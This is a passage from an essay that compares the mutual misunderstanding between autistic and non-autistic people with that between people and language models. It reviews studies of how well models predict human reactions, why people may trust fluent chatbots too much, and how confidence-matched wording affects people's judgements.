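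A guesser can reach an accuracy of 0.75 without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose people's true answers are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, and the guesser says 0.5 for everyone. The guesses will be wrong by 0.25 on average, so the accuracy will be 0.75. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about personality tests. Many of the predictions stayed close to the average person, and GPT-4 did best at going beyond the average, but only for some traits.

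People who tried to guess autistic adolescents' preferences in the preference study faced a similar problem. If autistic people's preferences vary more, digital twins will probably represent them less accurately than they represent non-autistic people, though these studies did not compare the two groups.

Information about the individual can help models predict what people will do, but more text is not always better. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models predicted people's choices more accurately when they had the preceding conversation as well as demographic facts. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get each step of a problem right. Like the people who had overestimated models, it guessed too high, by an average of 33 percentage points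 with a little context and 47 with more. Its estimates barely differed between the steps that learners got right and those they got wrong.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a person who was furious when a language model wrote as if they had abandoned a plan they had only postponed. When researchers later asked various models how the person had probably felt, only 13 of 40 answers were right, and most of the others predicted mild unease. Claude Sonnet identified the mistake in four of five attempts but never predicted the anger, while GPT-5.2 judged the feeling correctly all four times. This was a single exchange, and many people might have been only mildly annoyed by it. A model that predicts the typical reaction will be wrong about someone who reacts more strongly.

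### Where the analogy breaks down

The analogy with autistic and non-autistic people is weakest in how each side learns about the other. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, while most people have seen only a small part of what any model can do. Matthew Groh, a researcher quoted in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), says models are good at judging empathetic messages because they were trained on so many attempts to make another person feel heard. Milton similarly suggested that autistic people may know more about the non-autistic majority than the majority knows about them. If the same is true of models, they should predict people better than people predict them, and the misunderstanding would be less mutual than in Milton's account.

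The available studies cannot settle this, because predicting the result of an experiment and judging whether a chatbot's answer is right are different tasks. Models are also limited in how well they generalize from text. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports pointed criticism of one team's claim that a model could simulate people in any experiment describable in words. It also describes blind spots in models' predictions about gender, ethnicity and social norms. According to Park and colleagues, most training text comes from non-autistic people. A model might therefore understand the majority well but misjudge autistic people, as a non-autistic person might.

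The likely errors of trust also differ. Autistic speakers who told the truth about missing money aroused suspicion, but a chatbot may win too much trust because it writes fluently and politely even when it is wrong. *Large language models don't behave like people*, an MIT news article about work by Vafa and colleagues, adds in its headline that people may expect them to. It seems reasonable to infer that people judge both autistic speakers and chatbots too much by their manner, and so trust autistic speakers too little and chatbots too much, though no study has compared the two directly.

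The inference has exceptions. Several NeuroBridge users distrusted the program at first because it was an AI system, and one said their grandmother would more readily believe a professor or an autistic person. These users trusted it more when they found the character realistic and its explanations logical. Those are better reasons for trust than politeness, but the experiments with explanations showed that a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

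A chatbot's manner is also much easier to change than a person's, and the objections to masking do not apply to the wording of its answers. Steyvers and colleagues tested such a change by reanalysing only the judgements from their second experiment in which the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence. In these, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves, probably because someone can know that a chatbot may be wrong without knowing the right answer.
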